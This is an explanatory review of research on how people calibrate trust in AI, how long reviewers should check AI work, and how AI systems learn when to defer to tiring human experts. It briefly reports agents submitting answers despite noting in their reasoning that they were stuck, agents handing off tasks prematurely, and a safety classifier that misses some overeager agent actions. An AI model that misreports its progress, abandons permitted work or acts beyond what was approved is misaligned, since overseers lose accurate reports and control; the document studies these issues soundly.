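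The slow rule explains the lag, because at a rate of 0.03 it takes about 23 ships to close half the gap between an old estimate and the machine's new reliability. But it is still much faster than giving every past experience equal weight. If a machine has been right 950 times in 1,000 and then drops to 50%, someone who weighs all results equally will still think it is 91% reliable after another 100 uses, whereas the estimate would be 52% under the slow delta rule.

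People differed widely around these averages. Strickland and colleagues identified a clear best model for 83% of participants. Among those participants, a model with no learning fitted best for between 7% and 47%, depending on the condition, with the highest figure in the group whose machine's accuracy dropped only from 90% to 70%. Each participant had at most 160 experiences with the machine. Strickland and colleagues suggest that experts with much longer experience may grow confident and revise their beliefs only after a notable event.

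Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, found that trust did not track an automated assistant's reliability. Their 80 participants judged whether images contained more orange or more blue pixels, with the assistant's help. Over 300 trials, the assistant's reliability rose from 50% to 100% in steps of ten points for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. Participants saw the correct answer after each trial and rated their agreement with the statement "I can trust the automated system" every ten trials.

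Trust did not follow reliability in either group. People who started with the perfect assistant trusted it more throughout, although the assistant was right 75% of the time overall in both groups. Their first impression seems to have lasted, but this effect may not be dependable. In an earlier experiment, *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024) found no difference in trust between the groups, and again trust did not change with reliability.

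Participants' accuracy rose and fell with the assistant's. Holland and Neyedli take this as a sign of complacency, since people kept relying on the assistant as it got worse. The pattern shows that participants used the advice, but whether they used it too much depends on how well they could have done alone. With colours split 51 to 49, they may not have done very well.

The two sets of results may conflict partly because the studies asked different questions. Hutchinson and colleagues asked for a probability after every ship and reset the slider to 50% each time, so participants had to think of a number. Holland and Neyedli asked less often, and about a general attitude, while reliability changed in small steps. A person could notice that an assistant's reliability has dropped from 90% to 80% and still agree that it can be trusted.

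People often don't change their estimate of an AI's accuracy after seeing it succeed or fail. In *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used AI help for grammar, travel planning and questions about images, and learned after each of 30 trials whether the AI had been right. Their stated belief about its accuracy stayed the same in 67% of cases. When it did change, it changed by nearly as much as an ideal Bayesian learner's would. People were more likely to revise their belief when the result was further from what they expected.

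Some of the people who never moved the slider may have changed their minds by too little to bother moving it. But as a group they ended up less accurate than the others. Their estimates were off by an average of 29.5 percentage points at both the start and the end of a task, while everyone else's average error fell from 30.5 to 21.1.

### Learning to correct an AI's confidence

Many AI systems report how confident they are in an answer, and the figure is often too high. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether people can learn to correct for this. On each of 50 trials, 200 participants saw a one-second animation of coloured dots, followed by the AI's judgment of which colour was most common and its confidence. They then said whether the AI was right and immediately found out whether they were correct. The colours were in fact equally common, so participants could succeed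 only by learning how the AI's confidence related to its accuracy.

The AI was right half the time for everyone, but its confidence differed between four groups:

| AI's confidence | Participants' accuracy, trials 1–10 | Participants' accuracy, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

People corrected for the AI's overconfidence and underconfidence well enough to end up as accurate as the group with the standard AI. Reversed confidence was much harder to correct for. In that group, 44% of participants had failed to learn the pattern by the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in the others. They started with the natural assumption that higher confidence means higher accuracy, and feedback did little to change how they used the AI's confidence.

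The experiment also bears on negativity bias, because Li and Steyvers estimated separate learning rates for the AI's successes and errors. With the overconfident AI, people's general trust changed faster after errors (a rate of 0.46, against 0.29 after successes), but with the underconfident AI it changed faster after successes (0.51, against 0.14 after errors). In this task, errors did not always affect trust more than successes did, because people learned most from whichever outcome gave them more information about the AI.

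The task made learning unusually easy. The AI's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones so well that an ideal observer could have reached 97% accuracy. Participants also had only to judge the AI, and they earned a cent for each correct judgment. A developer who is mainly trying to finish a program has less reason to keep track of how an agent's confidence relates to its mistakes.

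### Why feedback matters

In all these experiments on learning, participants found out after each decision whether the AI had been right. Jones and colleagues tested what happens without that information. In their third experiment, they randomly assigned 420 students to see or not see the correct answer after each conversation. The adviser was right in all four opening rounds for some students and wrong in all four for others. In the fifth round, the adviser always argued against a correct answer that the student had been very confident about.

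Among students who had seen the correct answers, 67% gave up their own answer when the previously accurate adviser disagreed, compared with 21% for the inaccurate one. Among students who had received no feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance. Four rounds of wrong advice had not made these students more cautious, even though they had felt sure of themselves on those questions.

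An earlier experiment without feedback suggests that some awareness of errors may not be enough to reduce people's reliance on an adviser. Students rated the inaccurate adviser as wrong more often than the accurate one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but in the final round it persuaded them about as often (89% of the time against 90%).

Even with feedback, people were not fully cautious. In the first experiment, students saw the adviser give four wrong answers in a row, yet it still persuaded 61% of them on a fifth question they were unsure about. Holland and Neyedli's participants saw the true answer 300 times without changing their trust ratings. So feedback seems necessary for calibrating trust in tasks like these, but people also have to connect it with the machine's reliability and act on it.

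The things people can observe about an AI may not be the ones that matter. *Out of sync* (Nixon, Choi and colleagues, 2026) followed 48 students who worked in teams with an AI teammate over five weeks. Students' ratings of its helpfulness rose and fell from session to session with how much it said, and their earlier trust in AI made no detectable difference. Talking more may well have been helpful in a discussion, but it doesn't show whether an AI is right.

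### Six months of everyday use

Outside the laboratory, nobody shows users the correct answer after each decision. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) surveyed students and staff at a German university campus three times over about six months. The share who used AI for difficult problems was 52.4% in the first survey, 52.8% in the second and 73.9% in the third. The share who felt able to check whether solutions to such problems were correct rose from 85.7% to 91.4%, then fell to 68.1%. The share who thought they could solve difficult problems on their own fell from 90% to 73%.

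Meanwhile, participants' average rating of AI's reliability rose from 4.1 to 4.9 on an eight-point scale. They appeared to trust AI more and use it more for hard problems while feeling less able to tell when it was wrong. The share who used AI to check whether answers were correct also rose, from 52% to 70%, so some of their checking may have relied on the same kind of system that produced the answers.

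The evidence for a trend is weak. The three surveys had 21, 36 and 23 respondents, and some people left while others joined. In the third survey, each respondent accounted for more than four percentage points. Students made up 43% of the first sample and 61% of the last, which could explain some of the lost confidence. Hümmer and colleagues ran no statistical tests and had no comparison group without AI.

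It is also unclear whether the fall in confidence was a bad sign. The survey did not test whether people could find errors in AI answers, so their ability may have stayed the same while they became more realistic about it. On the hardest test problem in the third survey, 93.8% of those asked believed the AI's solution was correct, while only 47.8% of submitted answers were. Only people who had used ChatGPT were asked what they believed, so the two figures may describe different groups, and the gap does not establish serious overtrust.

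### When experience improves calibration

Experience improves calibration most when people soon learn the right answer, can tell that an error was the machine's, and have a reason to keep track. Software development sometimes meets these conditions. If an agent's code fails a test within seconds, the developer gets feedback much like that given to Li and Steyvers's participants. If the agent gives a program more access than it needs, the developer may not find out until someone abuses that access months later, and even then may not trace the problem to the agent. A developer can therefore become well calibrated about whether the agent's code works but remain badly calibrated about whether its commands are safe.

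Experience corrects people's trust in a machine only to the extent that they can see its mistakes. When errors stay hidden, more experience can make their trust less well calibrated. An agent that makes a mistake in 5% of cases will look 99% reliable to someone who discovers only one mistake in five, and people who stop checking discover even fewer. Small declines in reliability are also easy to miss, and many people may fail to learn a pattern that contradicts their assumptions, even with immediate feedback.

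## When is it reasonable to check less?

Someone who knows exactly how reliable a machine is will still miss some of its failures, because looking for them takes time that other work needs. The psychologist Neville Moray therefore argued that missed failures don't prove complacency. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) summarise his argument in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, explaining that even an operator who divides attention in the best possible way will miss some signals. Complacency means looking less often than the optimal rate, so diagnosing it requires first working out that rate. Moray and Inagaki added, in a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, that calling operators complacent blames them for what may be poor design.

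Bagheri and Jamieson worked out an optimal rate for checking the engine gauges in the 1993 complacency experiment, where participants also steered an aircraft and managed its fuel. In a pilot study, people looked at one display at a time to the beat of a metronome, which showed how performance on each task depended on how often they looked. The researchers then searched for the division of attention that minimised the sum of the share of automation failures missed, the share of time the aircraft spent outside its target area, and the share of time the fuel was out of range. The best strategy was to look at the gauges every 4.3 seconds, the steering display every 1.5 seconds and the fuel display every 8.5 seconds.

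These rates were almost the same whether the automation corrected 87.5% of malfunctions or 56%, because of how Bagheri and Jamieson penalized misses. In each ten-minute block, the more reliable system left two malfunctions uncorrected and the less reliable one left seven. Missing both of the two carried the same penalty as missing all seven. If every missed malfunction counted equally, the more reliable system would need fewer checks.

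Eye-tracking data from 24 people showed that those with the constantly reliable system looked at the gauges too rarely, which is complacency by Moray's standard. After the first half-hour, though, they began to look more efficiently, and by the eighth of 12 blocks they were similar to the other groups. Bagheri and Jamieson take this as evidence against complacency, which should grow with exposure to a reliable machine. But the people with the constantly reliable system still caught fewer failures than the other groups, so detection scores alone would not have shown the change.

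### The best checking time

An operator watching gauges has to decide how often to look. A reviewer of AI work usually has a finished item and has to decide how long to examine it. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, derives the best checking time from four quantities. A draft is wrong with probability *q*. If it has a defect, the reviewer needs *k* minutes on average to find it and *R* minutes to repair it. A missed defect costs *c* minutes later on. (Here *c* is the cost of a miss, not the cost of a check.)

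Lijo takes the chance of finding a defect from search theory, which the US Navy developed in the 1940s. If a defect is there, the chance of finding it within *V* minutes is

*s*(*V*) = 1 − e^(−*V*/*k*)

The expected cost of a draft to the reviewer and everyone who later relies on it is then

*V* + *q* × [*s*(*V*) × *R* + (1 − *s*(*V*)) × *c*]

In the first moments of a check, the reviewer has a chance of about *q*/*k* per minute of finding a defect, and finding one saves *c* − *R* minutes. Starting a check is therefore worthwhile only if *q* is greater than

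*q*₀ = *k*/(*c* − *R*)

After *V* minutes, the chance that the draft had a defect and the reviewer still hasn't found it is *q* × e^(−*V*/*k*). Once this has fallen to *q*₀, another minute of checking costs more than it saves. The best checking time is therefore

*V*\* = *k* × ln(*q*/*q*₀)

Suppose that a defect takes 5 minutes to find, 10 minutes to repair and 600 minutes to deal with if the reviewer misses it. Then *q*₀ is 5/590, or about 0.85%, and the best amount of checking depends on the AI's error rate as follows:

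| Drafts with a defect | Best checking time | Resulting catch rate | Defects missed per 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 8.5 |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 8.5 |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 8.5 |
| 0.5% | none | 0% | 5 |

The optimal catch rate falls from 92% to zero as the AI improves, so a low catch rate alone does not show neglect. The people who missed more tools in baggage images when tools were rare may have been making a similar trade-off. A real airport could not accept that trade-off, because missing a bomb is far worse than losing ten hours.

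More surprisingly, the last column shows that just as many defects get through when the error rate falls from 10% to 2%, although the reviewer saves eight minutes of checking per draft. The reviewer stops at the same remaining risk, *q*₀, whatever the risk was at the start, so a better AI saves time but doesn't make the finished work more accurate until its error rate falls below *q*₀. Below that point, the reviewer doesn't check at all, so every defect gets through, but there are fewer of them.

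The checking time saved depends on the factor by which the error rate falls. As long as the error rate stays above *q*₀, each tenfold reduction saves 11.5 minutes in this example. If the stakes were high enough to put *q*₀ below 0.1%, improving accuracy from 90% to 99% would save as much time as improving it from 99% to 99.9%.

Making defects easier to find does reduce the number missed. If tests or links to sources cut the average time to find a defect from 5 minutes to 2.5, *q*₀ also halves, to 0.42%. At an error rate of 10%, the best check then takes 7.9 minutes instead of 12.3 and misses half as many defects.

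### The cost of trusting too much

A reviewer needs to know the AI's error rate to choose the best checking time. Suppose that 20% of drafts are wrong but the reviewer believes that only 2% are. The reviewer then checks each draft for 4.3 minutes instead of 15.8, and 8.5% of drafts go out with a defect instead of 0.85%. Each additional miss takes up 590 minutes more than finding and repairing the defect would have, so the additional misses add an average of 45 minutes per draft. The shorter check saves 11.5 minutes, which leaves a net loss of 33.5 minutes per draft.

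In general, overestimating the AI's reliability by a factor of *m* (believing that the error rate is *q*/*m*) costs

*k* × (*m* − 1 − ln *m*)

minutes per draft, provided that the true error rate is above *m* × *q*₀. For a tenfold overestimate, the loss is therefore 33.5 minutes at any error rate above about 8.5%. Below that, the reviewer doesn't check at all and loses less because there are fewer defects to miss. At a true error rate of 5%, the loss is about 16 minutes.

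Underestimating the AI's reliability wastes less time than overestimating it. A reviewer who thinks the AI is ten times less reliable than it is spends 11.5 minutes too long checking, but catching more defects reduces the overall loss to 7 minutes. When the error rate is uncertain, it is safer to err toward distrust.

Smaller misjudgments of an agent's error rate also waste time. A user who notices only one in five of an agent's mistakes would think its error rate was 1% when it was really 5%. With the same figures as before, that user would check each draft for less than a minute instead of about nine, at a net loss of 12 minutes per draft. A timesheet would show only the faster work, so a manager who relied on it would wrongly conclude that the overtrusting reviewer was more productive.

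### When checking can stop

It is reasonable to stop checking altogether once the error rate is below *q*₀, but the reviewer can establish that only by checking. If exactly 0.85% of drafts were wrong, 352 drafts in a row would all be correct about 5% of the time. A reviewer must therefore audit at least 352 drafts without finding an error to conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.85%. The number required is roughly 3/*q*₀, so it rises with the stakes. If a missed defect wasted 100 hours instead of ten, the reviewer would need about 3,600.

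These audits must cover the same kind of task and find every defect. Ordinary checks give weaker evidence. If each check catches 58% of defects, which is the best catch rate when 2% of drafts are wrong, the reviewer would need about 610 clean results. A new version of the AI may have a different error rate, in which case the old audits no longer apply.

People may relax long before they have this much evidence. Arbital's *Valley of Dangerous Complacency* uses self-driving cars as an example. Drivers stay alert in a car that needs them to take over every day, and they can safely ignore one that never needs them to. The dangerous car would crash on one day in 100 unless the driver took over. If those days come at random, more than half of its drivers will see no problem in the first two months, but they would need about 300 uneventful days to conclude that problems are rarer than one day in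 100.

### What the results depend on

The most secure result is the direction of overtrust's effect. Lijo proves that, however detection depends on checking time, someone who expects fewer errors will spend the same time or less checking and miss the same number of errors or more. The proof still assumes that a draft has at most one defect that matters, that repairs work, that the reviewer decides in advance how long to check, and that the reviewer counts the full cost of a miss.

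The exact figures also depend on the exponential detection curve. If defects become steadily easier or harder to find as the check goes on, the best checking time no longer follows the logarithm of the error rate, and the share of missed defects drifts. If the reviewer stops at the first defect instead of completing a planned check, the share missed is 0.60% when 30% of drafts are wrong and 0.84% when 2% are, so slightly more defects get through with a better AI.

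The search time *k* may also change with use, though the model holds it fixed. If a tired reviewer takes twice as long to find a defect, *q*₀ doubles to 1.7%, and the best checking time at a 2% error rate falls from 4.3 minutes to 1.7. A tired reviewer then does best to stop sooner, but using a rested reviewer would be better still.

Lijo tested two of the model's predictions on AI reviewers rather than people. A Claude model from Anthropic checked financial briefs, each with nine figures, that a smaller Claude model had drafted. The instructions set the time lost at three minutes for each source figure looked up and ten hours for each missed error, so checking all nine figures was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts were wrong. As the stated error rate rose, the reviewer checked more on average, but in 96% of reviews it looked up either none of the figures or all nine. The prediction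 was that checking would increase gradually.

In another test, 30% of drafts were wrong, but the reviewer's instructions gave the error rate as 3%. The reviewer made about seven fewer lookups per brief than when it had the true rate, and 22.5% of briefs went out with a wrong figure, compared with none when it had the true rate. Based on the time the test assigned to each lookup and each missed error, overtrust saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135 minutes to missed errors. Adding an instruction to treat the drafter's record as unverified made little difference.

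The experiment supports the prediction about overtrust for an AI given explicit costs. It provides no evidence that people make the same calculation, since they seldom know the error rate or the cost of a miss. It also couldn't test whether the share of missed defects stays constant, because a full check always found the error.

### When the reviewer does not bear the loss

A reviewer can have good reason to check less even when this harms everyone else. Suppose the reviewer is an employee who bears only a tenth of the 600-minute loss from a missed defect. The employee's *q*₀ is then 10% instead of 0.85%, so the employee has no reason to check drafts when 10% of them are wrong. Without checking, the total loss rises from about 18 minutes per draft to 60.

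Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, analyse this conflict between worker and employer. They also give the worker the option of doing the task by hand. If the worker delegates it and detects an AI error, the worker redoes the task, with the usual chance of getting it wrong. The probability of success after delegation is

*p*ₐ + (1 − *p*ₐ) × *φ* × *p*_w

where *p*ₐ is the AI's success rate, *p*_w is the worker's, and *φ* is the worker's catch rate. Depending on their abilities, workers do best by working manually, by delegating without checking, or by delegating and checking. For workers who delegate and check, the model agrees with Lijo's if detection is exponential and the cost of checking rises in proportion to effort: the share of tasks with an undetected AI error stays constant as the AI improves.

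The difference arises when a better AI makes someone want to stop working by hand. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Success is worth 14 units more than failure to the worker and 26 units more to the employer. Delegating without checking lowers the chance of success by ten percentage points, so the worker loses 1.4 units on average. A worker who finds the manual work only mildly tiresome, equivalent to losing 1 unit, will therefore keep doing it.

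If the AI's success rate rises to 70%, delegating loses the worker only 0.7 units from lower success and saves 1 unit of effort. A worker who is poor at spotting AI errors now hands over the task without checking. The success rate falls from 75% to 70%, so the better AI leaves the employer worse off, even though the worker judges its ability correctly. Huang and colleagues also find that such losses become more common when workers overestimate the AI. Even a modest improvement in checking skill can do harm if it leads workers to delegate before they can catch enough errors to make delegation worthwhile for the employer.

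Huang and colleagues illustrate the model with data on a clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases with and without AI. The clinician got every diagnosis right in 17 cases without the AI and in 15 with it, and took about a third less time with it. The AI on its own got every diagnosis right in 14 cases. If the clinician always started from the AI's answer, as the model assumes, these figures imply a catch rate of only about 9%. That would fit the pattern of faster and worse work, but a difference of two cases could easily be chance.

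An employer who foresees this problem may not want the most reliable AI available. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Athey, Bryan and Gans model an organisation that chooses whether an employee or an AI makes a decision. The AI's choices may match the organisation's goals more closely, but if the AI will decide anyway, the employee has less reason to put effort into learning which option is best. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) likens this risk to people falling asleep at the wheel. When the organisation wants that effort, it becomes more likely to leave the decision to the employee, to invest less in the AI's reliability, and to adopt an AI that may be biased.

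Lijo's model gives no such reason to limit the AI's reliability, because the reviewer's effort serves only to find the AI's errors and becomes less valuable as those errors become rarer, while Athey, Bryan and Gans consider effort that produces new information about the decision. A less reliable AI makes sense only if the employee's contribution outweighs the harm from the additional errors, which is hard to believe when the employee's only job is to approve routine commands.

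In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua tested how AI quality affected the effort of 181 professional recruiters assessing job applications. Recruiters with a higher-quality AI spent less time and effort on the applications than those with a lower-quality one, and assessed them less accurately. In Lijo's model, low stakes alone can't explain the lower accuracy, because the share of missed errors never rises as the AI improves if the reviewer knows its error rate and completes the planned check. The recruiters may have overestimated the better AI, or they may have stopped forming their own judgments, like the worker in Huang and colleagues' example.

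Later studies differ on whether AI reduces effort. In a 2025 trial that Lijo reviews, physicians with access to GPT-4 spent about two minutes longer on each case and scored 6.5% higher for their reasoning about patient care. In a study that Dell'Acqua and colleagues published in 2026, consultants with GPT-4 worked faster but were less accurate. The researchers had chosen a task that looked like ordinary consulting work but that GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 took 30.9 minutes and were right 70.6% of the time, and those who also received an overview of how to prompt it took 26.2 minutes and were right 60.0% of the time.

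Lijo calculates that the AI was worth using on this task only if a wrong answer took less than about 48 minutes to correct. That would be a short time for correcting bad advice to a real client, but the consultants were in an experiment and may have had little to lose. They may have trusted GPT-4 too much, or they may have correctly judged that the task did not deserve more of their time. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by varying the stakes or by telling participants how often the AI is wrong.

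## How does an AI learn when to defer, and can it allow for a tiring reviewer?

An AI can learn when to defer by comparing its own chance of being right with the reviewer's. Most research on learning to defer concerns classification, such as deciding whether a chest X-ray shows pneumonia. The system has a predictor, which produces an answer for each case, and a routing rule, which either accepts that answer or sends the case to a person, called the expert. The expert then makes the final decision instead of approving a proposed answer.

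### The rule for a single case

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, score the system on each case by the error of whoever decided it:

loss = (1 − *r*) × (predictor's error) + *r* × (expert's error)

Here *r* is 1 if the system defers and 0 if it doesn't, and an error counts as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Averaged over many cases, the loss is the share of final answers that are wrong. It is lowest when the predictor always picks the likeliest answer and the system defers whenever

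P(expert is right on this case) ≥ P(predictor is right on this case)

Whether a model should defer depends on how tired the reviewer is, even when the case and the model stay the same. Suppose the model is 80% sure of its answer on an X-ray. A fresh radiologist would be right 90% of the time, so deferring cuts the chance of an error from 20% to 10%. A tired radiologist would be right only 75% of the time, so deferring raises the chance of an error to 25%, and the model should answer.

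Asking also takes up the expert's time. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) adds a known penalty for consulting each expert. If an interruption is as bad as 0.15 of an error, the expected loss from deferring to the fresh radiologist is 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.25, and the model should keep the case.

Accuracy is a poor guide for approval requests, because a reviewer who approves everything is right whenever the action is harmless. The comparison has to use costs instead, like the earlier test for whether a careful check is worth making. Here *p* is again the chance of harm and *L* the loss, but *c* is now the cost of an interruption and *q* is the reviewer's catch rate. If the alternative is to act without asking, and the reviewer never rejects a harmless action, asking is worthwhile when

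*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*

If a harmful action wastes ten hours and asking a reviewer takes 30 seconds, an agent whose reviewer catches 60% of harmful actions should ask about any action with more than a one-in-720 chance of being harmful. If the catch rate falls to 5%, the threshold rises to one in 60. Unlike a classifier, an agent can also leave the action undone and look for a safer one.

### Training the rule

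The share of wrong answers is hard to minimise directly. A small change to a neural network usually leaves all its answers unchanged, so the training algorithm can't use the error count to work out which changes would help. Researchers therefore minimise a surrogate loss, a smooth function chosen so that minimising it also minimises the errors.

Mozannar and Sontag treat deferral as one more possible answer. A network that sorts images into ten classes gets an eleventh output, "defer", and divides a total weight of 1 among the eleven. The loss on each training case is

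−ln(weight on the correct answer) − *e* × ln(weight on "defer")

where *e* is 1 if the expert got that case right and 0 otherwise. Training therefore always pushes weight toward the correct answer, and pushes weight toward "defer" only on cases the expert got right.

Over many similar cases, the loss is lowest when each option's weight is proportional to its chance of being right. In the X-ray example with a fresh radiologist, the model's best answer gets 0.8/1.9, or 42%, and "defer" gets 0.9/1.9, or 47%, so the system defers. With a tired radiologist, the weights are 46% and 43%, so the model answers. The optimal rule gives the same decisions, which is why Mozannar and Sontag call the surrogate "consistent".

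That guarantee covers networks flexible enough to represent any rule. *Who Should Predict?* (2023) proposes a surrogate with a guarantee for more limited models. If some available combination of predictor and routing rule makes no errors, minimising this surrogate finds such a combination.

A simpler method is to train the predictor alone, estimate the expert's accuracy separately, and give each case to whichever seems more likely to be right. Mozannar and Sontag give an example where this fails. The data contain a large group of cases that the expert always gets right and a smaller group that a simple predictor could learn. A predictor trained alone has to fit both groups, and it fits neither. If it is trained together with the routing rule, it can specialise in the smaller group and leave the rest to the expert.

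A predictor that specialises never learns the cases it hands to the expert, so it can't take them back if the expert tires and becomes less accurate.

### How language-model agents come to ask

For an agent built on a language model, asking a person is one possible next step, like reading a file or running a test. Developers use prompts, training and fixed product rules to influence when it asks.

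Prompting is the simplest approach. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) compares a template that always makes the model ask before answering with a prompt that lets it choose at each turn whether to ask or answer. The template makes the model ask even when the request is already clear, while the second prompt depends on the model's judgment.

The leading models of early 2026 were poor at judging when to ask for help. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured three to five pieces of essential information in each of 300 programming and database tasks. An agent usually had to start work before it could notice a gap. It could then question a simulated person, who supplied the missing information only if the question was about one of the gaps.

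When given all the information, the four models tested solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks within three attempts. When they had to ask for it, the best model solved fewer than 40% and the worst about 5%. None solved more than about one in eight of the programming tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model on the database tasks, asked questions about 61% of the gaps in those tasks, compared with 14% for GPT-5.3-Codex. In 45% of the Claude failures that Trinh and colleagues classed as failures of alignment, Claude wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway.

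Agents can also give up too soon. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) distinguishes two errors in coding agents. Over-persistence is carrying on after the agent has enough evidence that it can't get past an obstacle, and premature handoff is stopping before it has that evidence or while a repair is still possible. A developer who trains only against over-persistence could end up with an agent that hands over every task.

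Trinh and colleagues tried to avoid both errors by rewarding relevant questions. During training, the model gained 0.3 for each question about a real gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of a task, it also received a reward equal to the share of gaps it had found. Even without that final reward, asking a question increases the model's reward on average if the question has more than a one-in-four chance of being relevant. A 32-billion-parameter model learned to find more of the gaps and ask fewer irrelevant questions. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa, so it had probably learned something more general than which database terms are vague.

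*SpeakRL* (2025) likewise rewards a model for when and what it asks, using another language model to judge the questions. It reports a success rate 80% higher than before training.

An agent can also decide when to defer by estimating its own chance of success. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), a model updates this estimate as it works and hands the task to a stronger model when the expected benefit is large enough. The method works only if the estimate is well calibrated. If a model estimates a 95% chance of success when the true chance is 80%, it will keep tasks that it should have handed to a helper with a 90% chance.

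In these training methods, the simulated person usually stays the same however many questions the model asks. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) is a partial exception. It describes an assistant trained to recover details missing from a request for an image. One version was trained with a simulated user who answered every question, and another with a simulated user who could stop answering at any point and was more likely to stop as the questions went on.

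With a patient user, the untrained assistant recovered 28% of the hidden details, the patient-trained one 78% and the impatient-trained one 76%. With impatient users, the impatient-trained assistant recovered 66% and the patient-trained one 69%, so practice with impatient users gave no clear advantage even there. In a study with 76 people, the patient-trained assistant helped them match a picture better than the untrained one did, with fewer questions and in less time.

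The impatient simulated user stopped answering but didn't start answering carelessly. Careless answers to an approval request are more dangerous than silence, because an agent can tell when no reply has come but can't tell whether the person read the request before answering.

Product rules can limit an AI's requests for approval without any learning. In Claude Code's automatic mode, Anthropic lets the agent read and search files freely and edit files inside the project, where version control can undo mistakes. A classifier checks the remaining actions against a written policy that forbids more than 20 kinds of action. It reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into approving an action.

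The classifier first makes a quick decision about each action, then reasons about the ones it flagged. In Anthropic's tests, the second step cut the share of harmless actions wrongly flagged from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised the share of overeager actions missed from 6.6% to 17%. The figures for overeager actions come from only 52 real examples. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and tries another way, and the user takes over approvals only after repeated blocks. This keeps requests rare, but the rule doesn't account for how likely the user is to read them.

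### The cost of assuming a constant reviewer

Suppose the radiologist from the earlier example is fresh for the first half of the day and tired for the second, with an average accuracy of 82.5%. A system that uses only this average will defer all day on cases where the model's confidence is 80%, and 82.5% of the final answers will be right. A system that tracks the radiologist's accuracy as it changes will defer in the morning and use the model's answers in the afternoon, which raises the share of right answers to 85%.

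The gain disappears if the model's confidence is 95% or only 60%, because then the same party should decide all day. Mou and colleagues use the term "temporal crossing" for a change in whether the model or the expert is more reliable, and they show that tracking the expert's accuracy helps only when such crossings occur. They cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity, the share of healthy cases correctly cleared, fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. A fall that large could well change who should decide, but only on cases where the model's accuracy is between those two levels.

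If reviewing causes the fatigue, the expert's current accuracy isn't enough to decide when to defer. Suppose an expert is right on 90% of the first 50 cases they review in a day and 75% of any after that. One day, 50 cases arrive on which the model is 88% sure, followed by 50 on which it is 60% sure. A system that compares the two accuracies case by case will defer all 100, because the expert is always more accurate at that moment, and will get 82.5 right on average. If the model instead decides the first 50, the expert is still fresh for the harder cases, and the average rises to 89.

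Each request therefore has a hidden cost, which is the loss of accuracy on later cases. The single-case rule leaves this cost out.

### Planning around workload

Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, train a system to take that cost into account. Their method, FALCON, assumes that the expert's accuracy depends on *n*, the number of cases sent to the expert so far in the session. Accuracy first rises as the expert warms up:

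*w*(*n*) = *w*₀ + (*w*_peak − *w*₀) × (*n*/*n*₁)²

After *n*₁ cases, it declines along an S-shaped curve:

*w*(*n*) = *w*_floor + (*w*_peak − *w*_floor) / (1 + e^(*k*(*n* − *n*₂)))

Here *w*₀, *w*_peak and *w*_floor are the starting, highest and lowest accuracies, *n*₂ is the point where half the decline has happened, and *k* sets how steep the decline is. In one of Zhang and colleagues' example settings, with a session of 200 cases, accuracy starts at 90%, peaks at 100% after ten cases and is still 98% after 50. It then falls to 85% after 75 cases and 72% after 100.

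At each step, the system uses the current case and the count *n* to choose whether the expert or the AI decides. The count rises by one only when the case goes to the expert. The system learns by trial and error over whole sessions, with a point for each correct final answer, so it can learn to accept a slightly worse answer now to save the expert for later.

The AI must also keep the share of cases it defers to the expert within a set range. If it defers too often, training steadily raises the penalty for deferring until the share falls back within the range. A similar penalty applies if it defers too rarely. For example, if the range is 55% to 65%, the AI decides about 40% of cases itself.

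Zhang and colleagues tested FALCON on four sets of images: everyday objects, colon tissue, mouse bone, and photographs labelled with emotions. They compared it with four methods, including Mozannar and Sontag's, that assume an expert's performance stays constant. Two of the four can adapt to a new expert from a sample of their answers, but not to changes during a session. Each method's score was its accuracy averaged over every division of the work, from the expert deciding everything to the AI deciding everything. FALCON beat the best of the four by 3.0 points on everyday objects, 1.5 on mouse bone, 1.1 on emotions and 0.9 on colon tissue.

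The advantage was larger when the expert tired more. These are the scores on everyday objects after each method had trained on the fatigue pattern in question:

| Expert's fatigue | Best method that assumes a constant expert | FALCON |
|---|---|---|
| Slight | 78.8 | 79.6 |
| Normal | 73.1 | 76.9 |
| Rapid | 67.4 | 72.4 |

In the rapid-fatigue case, the expert's accuracy fell from above 90% to below 50% within 80 steps. Two of the methods that assume a constant expert then averaged less than the 65% the AI scored alone, although that average includes splits of the work where the exhausted expert decided nearly everything.

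Both the learning method and the memory of past workload mattered. Zhang and colleagues added a similar memory to a standard method but kept its usual training. Accuracy improved when the AI decided most cases and fell when the expert decided most of them. This fits the idea that a system has to plan its deferrals, since planning should matter most when it defers often.

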